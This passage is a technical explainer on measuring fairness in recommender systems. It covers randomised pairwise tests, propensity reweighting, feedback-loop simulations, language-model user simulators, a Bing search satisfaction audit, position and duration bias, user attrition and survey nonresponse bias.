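Beutel, Chen and colleagues at Google (2019) randomised much less of what users see in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*. They studied a large recommender that first retrieves a set of relevant items from the catalogue and then ranks them. For a small percentage of requests, they picked two items at random from the relevant set and showed them in positions two and three, in random order. They recorded which item the user clicked, if either, and how much the user engaged with it afterwards.

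Randomising the order matters because users tend to click less on items further down a list, whatever the items are. Because of this position bias, clicks in ordinary logs reflect both an item's position and users' real preferences. *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2020) deals with the same problem by adjusting a model's final scores.

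From the random pairs, Beutel and colleagues calculate

pairwise accuracy = P(the model ranks the clicked item above the unclicked one)

They compare this accuracy between clicked items from different groups, at equal levels of engagement after the click to avoid rewarding clickbait. They also calculate it separately for pairs from the same group and pairs that mix the groups, because overall accuracy can hide a difference in the mixed pairs. Suppose a model ranks six items from groups A and B in the order A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3, and the user clicks A1. The model has ranked A1 above two of the five other items, so its accuracy is two out of five. If the order is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 and the user clicks B1, the accuracy is again two out of five. But in the first list A1 is above two of the three items from group B, while in the second B1 is below every item from group A.

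The researchers examined a sensitive subgroup that made up about 0.2% of all items. The paper does not identify the subgroup, and it reports only ratios between accuracy figures. For pairs with one item from each group, the production model's accuracy was 35.6% higher when the clicked item came from outside the subgroup. For instance, an accuracy of 80% for those items and 59% for subgroup items would produce this ratio.

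To reduce the gap, the researchers added a term to the model's training objective. The term penalises any correlation between a clicked item's group and how far the model scores that item above the unclicked one. They used half of the random pairs for training and the other half to measure the result.

| Advantage of items outside the subgroup | Production model | Test model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that mix the groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |
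| Pairs from the same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |

The same-group gap did not shrink, but the training change did not target it. Beutel and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the subgroup's items being more alike and therefore harder to rank. When they removed very similar pairs, they found no meaningful difference.

The mixed-group gap closed partly because the model became less accurate for items outside the subgroup. The production model had ranked subgroup items above others about as often as users preferred them in the random pairs, and the test model did so more often. Someone who thinks exposure should match average demand could therefore object that the test model favours the subgroup. Beutel and colleagues consider the trade-off reasonable because it helps users find subgroup items when they want them. They also show that matching average demand can be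 unfair by their measure. A model that predicts the same click rate for every item in a group, equal to the group's average, is correct on average. But it ranks every item from the less popular group below all the others, even for users who want one.

In most of the live experiments with models trained this way, overall engagement was about the same as with the production system. This suggests the change did little harm to the platform as a whole. But because the subgroup makes up only 0.2% of items, overall engagement would barely change even if the effect on people who make or want those items were large. The fairness improvements in the table were measured by scoring the held-out pairs, not in live use. The paper does not report whether subgroup items received more clicks after the change.

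Random pairs probably annoy users less than TikTok's method does, since both items have already passed the retrieval stage and the rest of the list stays the same. They are also more useful for offline tests, because a platform can score any number of new ranking models on the collected pairs before launch. However, the labels are still clicks, and only a small fraction of the random pairs receive one. Collecting enough mixed pairs for a subgroup as small as this one could take a long time.

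The method's more serious limitation is its assumption that the retrieval stage is fair. If that stage discards most of the subgroup's likeable items, the discarded items never appear in a random pair, and the ranking can look fair while users see almost none of the subgroup's likeable items. TikTok's random traffic avoids this by drawing on the whole candidate pool. Dong and colleagues also propose showing users a sample of items that have passed retrieval but have not yet been ranked. Comparing this sample with random traffic would measure the fairness of retrieval, and comparing it with default traffic would measure the fairness of ranking.

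### Reweighting the log

Inverse propensity weighting tries to correct the log without any uniformly random recommendations. It gives each logged event a weight of 1 divided by the chance that the system would show that item to that user. If the chance was one in ten, a liked item counts ten times, for itself and for nine similar cases that the log missed. The estimate of U_k is then

estimated U_k = (number of shown and liked items in group k) / (sum of their weights)

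Suppose that in dataset B, the system had a 50% chance of showing each liked item from group 1 and was certain to show each one from group 2. The 100 logged likes for group 1 would have a total weight of 200, and those for group 2 a total weight of 100. The estimates would then be correct, at 0.5 and 1. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because the method uses the probabilities as additional information.

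The probabilities must be accurate and greater than zero. If the system recorded a 2% chance when the real one was 1%, the weighted count of likes would be half what it should be. Many recommenders sort items by score and show only the top ones, so items further down have no chance of being shown. Weighting can't correct for this because the log has no rows for those items.

A different problem is that very small probabilities make the estimate unreliable. Suppose 1,000 users would each like a certain video, and the system has a one in 1,000 chance of showing it to each of them. On average, the log will contain one like with a weight of 1,000, which gives the right total. But there is a 37% chance that the log will contain no likes, which would make the estimate zero, and two likes would make it 2,000. The method is correct on average, but its estimates vary widely for items that a system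 rarely shows, and fairness tests are often about these items.

Uniform random traffic amounts to inverse propensity weighting with equal weights. A platform can also favour promising items while giving every item a known, nonzero chance of appearing, which should bother users less than uniformly random items would. Dong and colleagues advise against this because tracking the exact weights becomes harder as the number of user–item pairs grows, and mistakes would bias the result. Beutel and colleagues are doubtful about unbiased offline evaluation in general because there are so many items, each gets little feedback, and users and items change quickly. Neither paper compares its method with inverse propensity weighting, so they do not show how much accuracy a platform with reliable probabilities would lose by reweighting its log instead.

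## Feedback loops after deployment

Random traffic and reweighting can correct the log of a running system, but even a perfectly corrected log describes only the users, items and model from the period it covers. Once a platform launches a new recommender, that recommender determines what can appear in the next log.

A deployed recommender system shows each user some items, and users can respond only to those items. The platform logs the responses, and engineers train the next model on the updated log. That model then selects the items users see, and the cycle repeats. Because of this feedback loop, a fairness score computed from the first log may not apply to a model trained several cycles later.

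### How a small lead grows

Suppose users like two provider groups equally, so each group's share of clicks matches its share of exposure. Group 1 happens to start with 60% of the clicks. Each new model gives exposure in proportion to the square of the clicks in the latest log. If s is group 1's current share, then

next share = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First log | 60% | 40% |
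| After one round | 69% | 31% |
| After two rounds | 84% | 16% |
| After three rounds | 96% | 4% |

An offline test of the first new model would measure a 69% share for group 1. Two models later, the share is 96%, although nobody's tastes have changed. The test data also shift. In the last log, 96% of the held-out clicks are on group 1, so a model that ignored group 2 would still find nearly all of them. Stoecker and colleagues describe how logged feedback makes the training data less representative and, when it enters the test set, makes the evaluation less representative too.

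The gap grows because exposure is proportional to the square of clicks, which squares the ratio between the groups in every round, from 1.5 to 2.25, then 5.1 and 25.6. A real recommender can behave similarly if it shows only the highest-scoring items, because an item with a slightly higher score can then get the whole slot. If exposure were proportional to clicks, the split would stay at 60% to 40%, preserving an accidental lead. If exposure were proportional to the square root of clicks, group 1's share would fall to 55%, 53% and 51%, and settle at 50%.

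The speed also assumes that each model learns only from the latest log. If every round added the same number of clicks and the models learned from all of them, group 1's exposure would rise more slowly, to 69%, 77% and 83%. A little balancing would not help much. If the platform split 10% of exposure evenly between the groups and used the squared rule for the rest, group 1 would still end up with about 95%.

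In this example, the growth is clearly unfair because users like both groups equally. In practice, as Stoecker and colleagues point out, a loop can also bring a good item to more people, and it is hard to tell whether an item is popular because of its quality or because the system promoted it.

Deployment can also change who uses the platform. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a platform that starts with 496 active users from one group and 504 from another. Only users who get a favourable decision from the model stay, and new users are more likely to come from whichever group is larger. The second group ended up with 8.9% of users. Those who stayed were the most interested, so a fairness score based on their behaviour would miss everyone who had left.

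### Twenty rounds of film recommendations

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated a feedback loop with a MovieLens dataset of about a million ratings by 6,040 people. They trained three algorithms, generated recommendations for everyone, updated each user's profile with the films the simulated user accepted, and trained the algorithms again. They repeated this for 20 rounds.

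The paper first shows why popularity bias should compound. Suppose a log has N ratings of films with average popularity P. If users accept K recommended films whose average popularity is higher by θ, then

new average popularity = P + K × θ / (N + K)

If the log holds a million ratings and users accept 20,000 recommended films that average θ = 300 more ratings each than the films in the log, the log's average popularity rises by about 6 ratings per film. The next model is trained on a log that leans slightly more towards popular films, so its recommendations do too. This argument rests on the assumption that recommended films are already more popular than those in the log, so it explains how an existing bias grows but not where it comes from.

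In the simulation, the average popularity of recommended films rose for all three algorithms. The share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user fell, most clearly for BPR, which had started with relatively broad coverage.

Mansoury and colleagues also compared the mix of genres in men's and women's profiles. Women had supplied a quarter of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, women's profiles moved further from their original mix than men's did and came to resemble the initial average for all users, which mostly reflected men's choices. This could make a later test of user-side fairness misleading. Women's held-out data would increasingly consist of films the system had recommended, so the gap in nDCG between men and women might shrink even if the recommendations suited women less well.

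However, the simulated users' chance of accepting a film depended only on its position in the list, so someone who disliked horror was as likely to accept a horror film in first place as a fan was. Real users could slow the drift by ignoring poor suggestions. Mansoury and colleagues also stress that the drift was in the system's record of people's tastes, which may differ from their actual tastes.

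### Equal exposure, unequal networks

A platform might try to stop a feedback loop by correcting exposure in every round of recommendations. Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, using a simulated social network that suggests people to connect with. Three of the four researchers had worked at LinkedIn.

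The simulated network had 1,000 members, 65% from a majority group and 35% from a minority. Majority members began with about 30% more connections on average. The simulation ran for 2,500 steps and was repeated ten times. Each recommendation list suggested 20 people. A member was more likely to connect with a suggested person if the member already had a large network, or if the two had many connections in common or similar characteristics. Members with larger networks also received lists more often.

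Without any fairness rule, the majority's lead in network size grew from 30% to 60%, and its members got 75.5% of the exposure. A rule that equalised average exposure reduced this share to 66.3%, close to the group's 65% share of members. The gap in network size still grew, though more slowly, and minority members ended up with only about two more connections each than without the rule. Anyone who checked only exposure would probably have missed this. The rule did not correct for majority members receiving more lists and making more connections from each one.

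A second rule gave both groups the same average chance of gaining a connection from appearing in a list. The majority then received 65.4% of the connections people gained by being recommended. But it received 68.7% of all new connections when those gained by people viewing the lists were included, so the gap still grew.

To see where such a loop ends up, Akpinar and colleagues analysed a simpler model, in which newcomers join one at a time and each makes one connection. A newcomer accepts a suggested member of the same group with probability p and a member of the other group with probability 1 − p. After a refusal, the system tries again. If the system suggests each group in proportion to its size, the minority's share of all connections settles at

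limit = ½ × [ r + r × A + (1 − r) × B ]

A = rp / (rp + (1 − r)(1 − p))

B = r(1 − p) / (r(1 − p) + (1 − r)p)

Here r is the minority's share of members, A is the chance that a minority newcomer connects to a minority member, and B is the same chance for a majority newcomer. The paper also allows p to differ between the groups. With r = 0.35 and p = 0.7, the limit is 33.3%. Without the exposure rule, a member's chance of being suggested depends on the size of their network, and the limit is 32.2%. The rule therefore reduces the majority's lead in average network size from 13% to 8%, but can't eliminate it.

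These limits don't depend on the starting network. The gap settles because p is fixed. In the full simulation, people with larger networks also accept more suggestions, which strengthens the loop, much as squaring does in the example with two provider groups. The paper shows that the simpler model can reach equal network sizes, but only with a rule that keeps adjusting to the minority's current share of connections.

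Akpinar and colleagues chose these behavioural assumptions rather than estimating them from a real network. They acknowledge that people with very large networks might stop using suggestions, which would weaken the loop.

### Early and late interventions

A feedback loop can also make recommendations fairer. *Break the Loop* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021) simulated a music recommender that moved male artists down by a set number of positions. According to a summary by UPF, a university in Barcelona, the simulated users began listening to more women, and the recommender eventually learned from the change. *It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024) found that the choice of re-ranking strategy affected gender fairness over time more than assumptions about how listeners choose did.

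The timing of an intervention may matter as much as its design. In *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) simulated a platform with 100 creators and 49,500 users who all agreed on which creators were better. Users followed a recommended creator only if that creator was better than everyone they already followed. The outcome counted as fair to the i-th best creator if at most i − 1 others had at least as many followers.

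When recommendations were proportional to popularity, some creators got a fair outcome in only 57% of simulations. Random recommendations did about as well, at 58%. Starting with two rounds in which equal groups of users saw every possible pair of creators in both orders raised the lowest rate to at least 80%, with no loss of user satisfaction.

When the simulation started from real MovieLens histories of different lengths, the advantage disappeared once the history included about 5% of the dataset's interactions. With 12% or more, even random recommendations were less fair than popularity-based ones. Some unfair outcomes were permanent. For example, if everyone already follows the best and third-best creators, nobody has a reason to follow the second-best, whatever the system recommends. That result depends on users never unfollowing anyone or changing their minds, so unfair outcomes may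 be easier to reverse on a real platform.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) concludes that no fairness intervention is best for every system, because its effect depends on how the feedback works. A platform would have to measure its own feedback loop to tell which of these simulations, if any, resembled it.

### Evidence from live systems

All of these long-run results come from simulations. The follower model that Jaoua and colleagues used has some real-world support because its developers compared it with data from Twitter and Twitch, but that comparison did not test the new intervention. The daily estimates from TikTok come from a live system, but they cover only two weeks and do not track the effect of successive models.

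Stoecker and colleagues' 2025 review best shows how much live evidence exists. Of its 24 studies, 13 measured only performance, such as clicks or ranking quality, and four measured only fairness. Seven measured both, and six of those were about recommenders. Measuring both is especially important in a feedback loop, because users who get worse recommendations may click less or leave, which changes the data for the next model.

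Only three of the ten studies that ran a live A/B test measured fairness, compared with eight of the 14 that relied entirely on simulation. An A/B test can also miss the feedback loop if it ends before the effects build up, and letting both versions learn from the same log can distort the result.

These 24 studies are unusual, since the review cites a survey of popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without any updates. The simulations are also hard to compare because researchers have no standard simulator. The measures need work too. Rampisela discusses the theoretical limits of item fairness measures over several rounds of recommendations but leaves testing them to future research.

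### Simulated users built on language models

Mansoury and colleagues' simulated users followed a simple formula. Newer simulators instead give a language model a description of a person and prompt it to respond to recommendations as that person would. One of these, *SimUSER* (2025), costs only about $0.0013 per user.

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a feedback loop for 15 rounds on two Amazon product datasets, with language models acting as users. In each round, every simulated user picked one of five recommended products, and the researchers retrained the recommender. The table shows the Gini coefficient of exposure for 11,924 toys and games. SASRec and Mamba4Rec score items directly, while TIGER and OneRec generate a code that identifies the item to recommend.

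| Recommender | First round | Fifteenth round |
|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.903 | 0.916 |

Exposure became more concentrated with all four. On a smaller set of office products, the final values were between 0.966 and 0.993. The maximum for that set is 0.998, which would mean that everyone saw the same five products.

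These numbers are weak evidence of how fast concentration would grow on a real site, because Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, did not calibrate the simulated users against real behaviour, and required them to choose something from every list. Even when language-model users are free to refuse, they tend to be too agreeable. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that they accept most film recommendations, whereas real users reject nearly half.

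Comparisons between groups might still be useful if simulated users were too agreeable to the same degree in every group. But *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that a simulated user's activity setting, which was supposed to change only how long the user browsed, also affected the user's preferences and, as a result, evaluations based on satisfaction. A test with these users could therefore show a difference between heavy and casual users even if the recommendations suited both equally well.

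*SimBench* (2025), a general test of how well language models predict human answers, found that the models did worse on specific demographic groups than on whole populations. Scores fell relatively little for gender and age, by 1.2 and 1.5 points. The test used the questions on which groups differed most, so the drops may be smaller on other questions.

The closest direct comparison of simulated and real users by group concerns customer service rather than recommendations. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked people to complete retail tasks, such as changing an order, by chatting with an AI agent. They chose 18 tasks on which the agent had succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time with simulated users, and measured the simulation's error as

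error = sum over difficulty levels of [ share of human attempts × | success with humans − success with simulated users | ]

| US participants | Agent's success rate | Simulation error |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The tasks were spread evenly over six difficulty levels, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50%. This almost exactly matches the first group's result but overestimates the second group's by more than ten percentage points. A company that tested only with simulated users would have missed the difference between the groups.

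The study used the same simulated users for every comparison and did not ask them to imitate either dialect. It therefore shows that a generic simulated user represents some people better than others, but not whether a more specific description would fix the problem. It also tested only one agent, GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks ranged from 67% to 76% depending on which language model played the user, a difference almost as large as the gap between the two groups of speakers.

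Checks of this kind are still rare for simulated users of recommenders. *SimUSER* warns that language models may under-represent some groups and leaves the analysis of those groups to future work. *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) teaches researchers to check simulators for demographic bias and to keep statistical validation separate from finding out why a simulated user made a choice. For example, a simulated 70-year-old might give a convincing reason for skipping a song even if real 70-year-olds usually play it.

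## Clicks and watch time as evidence of unequal service

A platform records what its listeners play and skip, so it can compare 70-year-olds with younger people without simulating anyone. But differences between the groups are hard to interpret. If older listeners click on fewer recommendations, the system may be choosing worse songs for them, which would clearly be unequal service. The difference may also have causes that are not clearly unequal service. Older listeners may use the service for a different purpose, click less out of habit, or see less of each list because they use a different device.

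### Equal satisfaction, unequal clicks

A simple model separates these causes:

click rate = v × [ s × c_like + (1 − s) × c_dislike ]

Here v is the share of recommended items that users view, and s is the share of viewed items that they would like. Users click on a viewed item with probability c_like if they would like it and c_dislike if they would not. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) uses a fuller version in which these probabilities also depend on position, because people trust items near the top and sometimes click on them against their preferences.

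The table applies the model to two invented groups.

| | Younger users | Older users |
|---|---|---|
| Items viewed (v) | 80% | 60% |
| Viewed items they would like (s) | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of clicking a viewed item they would like | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of clicking a viewed item they would not like | 10% | 5% |
| Click rate | 28% | 13.5% |

The younger users click twice as often, although both groups like half of what they view. Equal click rates can be just as misleading. If the younger users' recommendations worsened until they liked only 14% of them, their click rate would fall to about 13.5% and the gap would disappear.

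Better recommendations raise s, but s also depends on users' tastes, since a catalogue may hold little that one group wants. A user's task can change the click chances, because someone who only wants the day's headlines may read them without clicking. Habits also change the click chances, while an item's position and the interface mainly change v. A gap in clicks between two groups therefore measures a gap in s only if the groups have the same v and the same two click chances, or if analysts can correct for the differences.

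Habits differ between groups. Urman and Makhortykh (2023), in *You are how (and where) you search?*, tracked the desktop browsing of 1,121 people in spring 2020. In Switzerland, people aged 18 to 34 made 11.8 web searches a day, compared with 6.3 for those aged 55 and over. The gap was smaller in Germany (9.5 and 8.0), so a correction for age that works in one country may fail in another.

### An audit of Bing

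The fullest attempt to separate satisfaction from these other differences comes from web search. In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017) examined two weeks of Bing logs from February 2016, covering 32 million result pages shown to 4 million desktop and laptop users in the US.

Users had given their age and gender when they registered. The researchers also predicted both from users' search histories and excluded anyone whose predicted age or gender did not match what they had given. This removed false entries, but probably also people whose searches were unusual for their group. Of the remaining users, fewer than 1% were under 18, 13% were 18 to 34, 41% were 35 to 54, and 45% were 55 to 74.

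The audit used four measures:

- Graded utility estimates satisfaction on four levels from the outcome of a search and the effort it took.
- The reformulation rate is the share of queries that users followed with a reworded one, which suggests that the original search failed.
- The page click count is the number of clicks on a result page.
- The successful click count includes only clicks after which the user stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds.

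Older users did better on all four measures, but they had searched for different things. About 30% of their queries were navigational, or searches for a particular website, compared with 13% for younger users. Younger users made rare queries more often. Mehrotra and colleagues tried three ways to correct for these differences. None of the comparisons showed a meaningful difference between men and women.

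| Comparison | What it held constant | Older users' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | Nothing | Large |
| Matched contexts | Query, results and apparent intent | Much smaller |
| Statistical model | Topic and difficulty of the query | Slight, but larger for hard queries |
| Pairs of users | Query | Slight |

To match contexts, the researchers kept only navigational queries that every group had made at least ten times. For each query, they found the result on which users most often ended their search successfully, and kept only searches that ended there and had the same first eight results. This left 1.2 million result pages, less than 4% of the data. Different queries and intentions therefore probably explain much of the raw gap. But the matching also removed every search that ended without a successful click, so it could not show whether one group gave up more often.

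The statistical model covers all types of query:

expected score = f⁻¹(α + β × difficulty)

The function f depends on the type of measure (for click counts, it is the logarithm). Each combination of age, gender and topic has its own α and β, built from shared effects of age, gender and topic plus an adjustment for the combination. To estimate difficulty, the researchers ranked each group's queries by graded utility and averaged the rankings. If a group got worse results on every query, its ranking would stay the same, so the poor results would not be counted as query difficulty. However, the model cannot detect whether people who search for the same topic want the same thing.

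For the pairwise comparison, Mehrotra and colleagues picked two users from different groups who had made the same query and judged which was more satisfied. If only one of them reworded the query, the other counted as more satisfied. Otherwise, the two had to differ by more than 0.4 in graded utility (which runs from −1 to 1), by more than two successful clicks, or by smaller amounts in both. These margins were 2.5 times the largest effects the researchers attributed to demographic differences. The chance that the older user was more satisfied was close to 50% for every pair of age groups. Rewording had no such margin, so if younger people reword queries more readily, this habit would be wrongly counted as dissatisfaction.

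The researchers repeated the pairwise comparison for a competing search engine, using a week of 2011 data from a consumer panel, and again found a slight lead for older users. Because two independently built search engines showed the same pattern, the researchers thought an unmeasured difference between age groups was a more likely cause than better service. For example, older people may read more slowly and so stay on a useless page for 30 seconds, which would make them appear satisfied. Slower reading can't explain the competitor's result, because the panel data included only page clicks.

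### From search to recommendation

These corrections are harder to apply to a recommender. A search query partly reveals the user's task, and many people who type the same query get the same results. Someone who opens a video app types no query and gets a list that hardly anyone else sees. Analysts would have to match users on weaker evidence, such as being shown the same video in the same position at the same time of day.

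No later study appears to have applied the full set of corrections to a live recommender. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, asked similar questions offline, with data from Last.fm and MovieLens. Unlike in the Bing results, nDCG fell with age and was lower for women than for men. The researchers trained a model to predict each user's nDCG from age, gender, activity, how popular the user's tastes were and, for Last.fm, country. Activity was the best predictor. Older people used Last.fm less. Of those aged 34 and over, 24% were in the least active of seven groups, compared with 11% of those aged 18 and under.

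Even if age appears to matter little after adjusting for activity, Neophytou and colleagues caution against treating the system as fair, because poor recommendations may be why some people use a service less. In that case, the adjustment would remove part of the unfairness the analysis was supposed to measure.

### What people view

Position bias arises partly because fewer people see items further down a list. The usual correction relies on the examination hypothesis, which holds that people must view an item before clicking on it and that its position has no further effect once they have viewed it. Suppose 6% of users click on the first song in a list, which everyone views, and 3% click on the fifth, which 40% view. Dividing clicks by views gives 6% for the first song and 7.5% for the fifth, so the fifth is more appealing.

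This correction requires accurate viewing rates, but most research assumes these rates rather than measuring them. *A Probabilistic Position Bias Model for Short-Video Recommendation Feeds* (Jeunen, 2023) tested the logarithmic discount used in nDCG against a million sessions on a social media platform. Each post filled most of the phone screen, so the app could record what people viewed, and the data included experimental changes to the order of posts. The logarithmic discount predicted views in the top five and top ten positions less accurately than any other curve tested. Accounting for how far each person usually scrolled improved the predictions.

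In a special case of Jeunen's own curve, the chance of viewing position r is 1/r. In the earlier example of a five-song list with independent artists in the last two places, these weights would reduce the independents' exposure from 28% to 20%.

*Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) showed with simulated audits that the choice of attention curve can reverse a conclusion about fairness. Suppose a group holds positions two, three and four in a list of ten, which is 30% of the places. It gets 34% of the exposure under the logarithmic discount, but only 20% if each position gets a fifth of the attention of the one above.

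A single position-bias curve may not fit every user group, which is a risk for user-side fairness. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) found that position bias in web search varies with the kind of information people want. Position could therefore affect clicks differently for groups with different tasks, even on the same page.

Many streaming services use a carousel interface, with stacked rows that users swipe sideways. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) analyses eye-tracking data from 87 people who chose films on 2,375 screens. Their attention peaked at the top left and again at the top right, and after swiping, they looked most at the right-hand side of the new page. They viewed the first film in the top row on 91% of screens, but the row's title on only 26%.

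The examination hypothesis also seemed to fail. When people viewed the second film in the top row, they clicked on it 3.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the second film in the sixth row. Because the rows were in random order, Kang and colleagues concluded that position affects clicks even after people have viewed an item. But every participant saw the same 30 screens, so each position held at most 30 different films, and the films in the top row may have been more appealing by chance. The study also didn't examine differences between users, so it can't show whether carousels affect age groups differently.

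### Watch time and likes

In apps where videos play automatically, there may be no click to record, so platforms rely heavily on watch time, which depends on the length of the video. Suppose one group likes 20-second comedy clips and watches 90% of each, while another likes two-minute cooking videos and watches 60%. The comedy fans watch each video for 18 seconds and the cooking fans for 72, so the cooking fans seem better served if the platform compares time, and the comedy fans do if it compares percentages. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) adds that people replay short videos more often, which inflates their watch time relative to their length.

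Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, tried to correct for such effects on YouTube Shorts. Their model predicts each type of response in two parts. The baseline uses only the video's length, the viewing session and the user's general tendencies, and the remainder is meant to reflect the user's interest in the particular video. For predicting likes, the baseline alone scored 0.19 on a measure of accuracy for rare events, the remainder alone 0.07, and the two together 0.32, so a like depends heavily on who is watching and in what circumstances. In a 14-day A/B test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

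That result supports using the method to rank videos, but a fairness analyst would need to use it carefully. If a group rarely likes anything because its recommendations have been poor for years, the baseline includes its low rate of likes as a general tendency, and the remainder may no longer show the problem.

Likes are also rare. Suppose 1% of one group's views lead to a like, compared with 0.9% of another's. A standard test would need about 150,000 views from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the groups instead finished 50% and 45% of videos, which is the same relative difference, about 1,600 views from each would be enough. Both sample sizes would need to be larger if a few people supplied many of the views. Platforms therefore have an incentive to use the more plentiful signals, even when they are less closely related to satisfaction.

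Whether a recommendation makes people more likely to return becomes clear only later, and *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, argues that clicks and likes are not enough to show it. Immediate behaviour can also be a poor guide to interest. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's earlier rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, users surveyed about it agreed only 48.3% of the time.

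### Users who leave

When the most dissatisfied users leave, their group's average score can rise. Suppose a platform has 1,000 older listeners. Half of them like 60% of their recommendations and the other half like 20%, for an average of 40%. If 400 of the less satisfied listeners leave, the average among those who remain rises to 53%. Younger listeners with an average of 50% would now appear worse served, although nobody's recommendations have changed.

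People may also use a service less without leaving it entirely. Neophytou and colleagues suggest that someone who finds a service unreliable may keep it for easy requests, which usually succeed. They present this as a finding of the Bing audit, but that audit did not track whether people reduced their use. In their own results, the least active Last.fm users got better recommendations than slightly more active ones, which fits this explanation. But new users also name some favourite artists when they join, which could also explain the better recommendations, and the dataset does not show who left.

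Changes in which users leave can also make an improvement look like a decline. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a platform that new users keep joining and where better recommendations make people less likely to leave. In one example, a new algorithm raises recommendation quality for a poorly served segment from 0.25 to 0.44 and lowers it for a well-served segment from 0.75 to 0.70, almost halving the gap between them. By Ma's formulas, average quality rises at first from 0.625 to 0.637 but eventually settles at 0.611, lower than before the change. One reason is that more of the poorly served users stay, which increases their share of the population from 25% to 35%.

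To limit this problem, a platform can track everyone who was active on a given date and report, for each group, how many have left and the scores of those who remain. People also leave for reasons unrelated to recommendations, so a higher departure rate in one group is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove unfairness.

### When behaviour is the best evidence

Despite these problems, behaviour contains information about satisfaction. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), people who said they were dissatisfied with a video had engaged with it less than they did with videos on average. Behavioural data also cover every active user and arrive continuously, whereas few people answer questionnaires. For a small group or a sudden fault, behavioural data may be the only evidence available in time.

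Clicks and watch time are most convincing as evidence of unequal service when a group's behaviour changes suddenly. If older listeners begin skipping twice as many songs on the day a new model launches, and younger listeners do not, a long-standing difference in habits can't be the cause. A change in the mix of users or in the interface could still explain it, so randomised comparisons are stronger evidence.

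If a gap between groups persists, analysts need to check further. They can compare people who use the same device and see items in the same position, and estimate viewing rates separately for each group. They can also use several signals with different weaknesses, since slow reading may lengthen visits but should not reduce the number of reworded searches. Even a small survey of each group can show whether a click or a finished video is equally good evidence of satisfaction in both.

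As a control, Neophytou and colleagues also grouped users by the last digit of their ID, which should have no effect on recommendation quality. They found no significant difference between these groups. If such a grouping regularly showed a gap, the analysis would be producing false alarms.

Analysts should also report the gap before and after each adjustment, especially when adjusting for users' activity and clicking habits, because poor service may have changed both.

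## Surveys, user studies and perceived fairness

When an older listener skips a song, the log does not show whether they disliked it, had heard it too often or were interrupted. Explicit feedback can supply the reason, and can also capture attitudes that behaviour does not clearly reveal, such as whether people trust a service or feel it ignores their tastes.

A star rating records a user's opinion of one item. With an in-product survey, a short question shown inside the app, the platform can ask about a whole list and choose at random who sees the question. Complaints can reveal problems nobody thought to ask about, like the narrow range of songs in the invented music service. Interviews reach few people, but an analyst can use them to learn what users mean by "fair" before picking a formula for it.

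The people who volunteer feedback are rarely typical. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* suggests that people tend to give feedback on things they like, which would make average ratings too high. Complaints come from people who are unhappy enough to write and know where to complain. Suppose 2% of unhappy younger users complain, compared with 0.5% of unhappy older users. If the platform gets the same number of complaints from each group, there are four times as many unhappy older users as unhappy younger ones.

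### Who answers a survey

Inviting users at random removes some of this bias, but most people ignore the invitation. In this invented example, a platform asks 1,000 users from each group whether they are satisfied.

| | Younger users | Older users |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users among the 1,000 invited | 700 | 500 |
| Satisfied users who answer | 10% | 14% |
| Dissatisfied users who answer | 10% | 6% |
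| Number of answers | 100 | 100 |
| Satisfied users among those who answer | 70% | 70% |

The survey shows no gap, although the real gap is 20 percentage points. Dissatisfied older users might ignore the question because they expect nothing to change. The overall response rate would not reveal the problem to the platform, because it is 10% in both groups.

If s is the share of users who are satisfied, and r_sat and r_dis are the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, then

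measured satisfaction = s × r_sat / [ s × r_sat + (1 − s) × r_dis ]

The result is correct only if the two response rates are equal, and the answers alone can't show whether they are. Without assumptions about the 900 older users who did not answer, the true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 7% to 97%.

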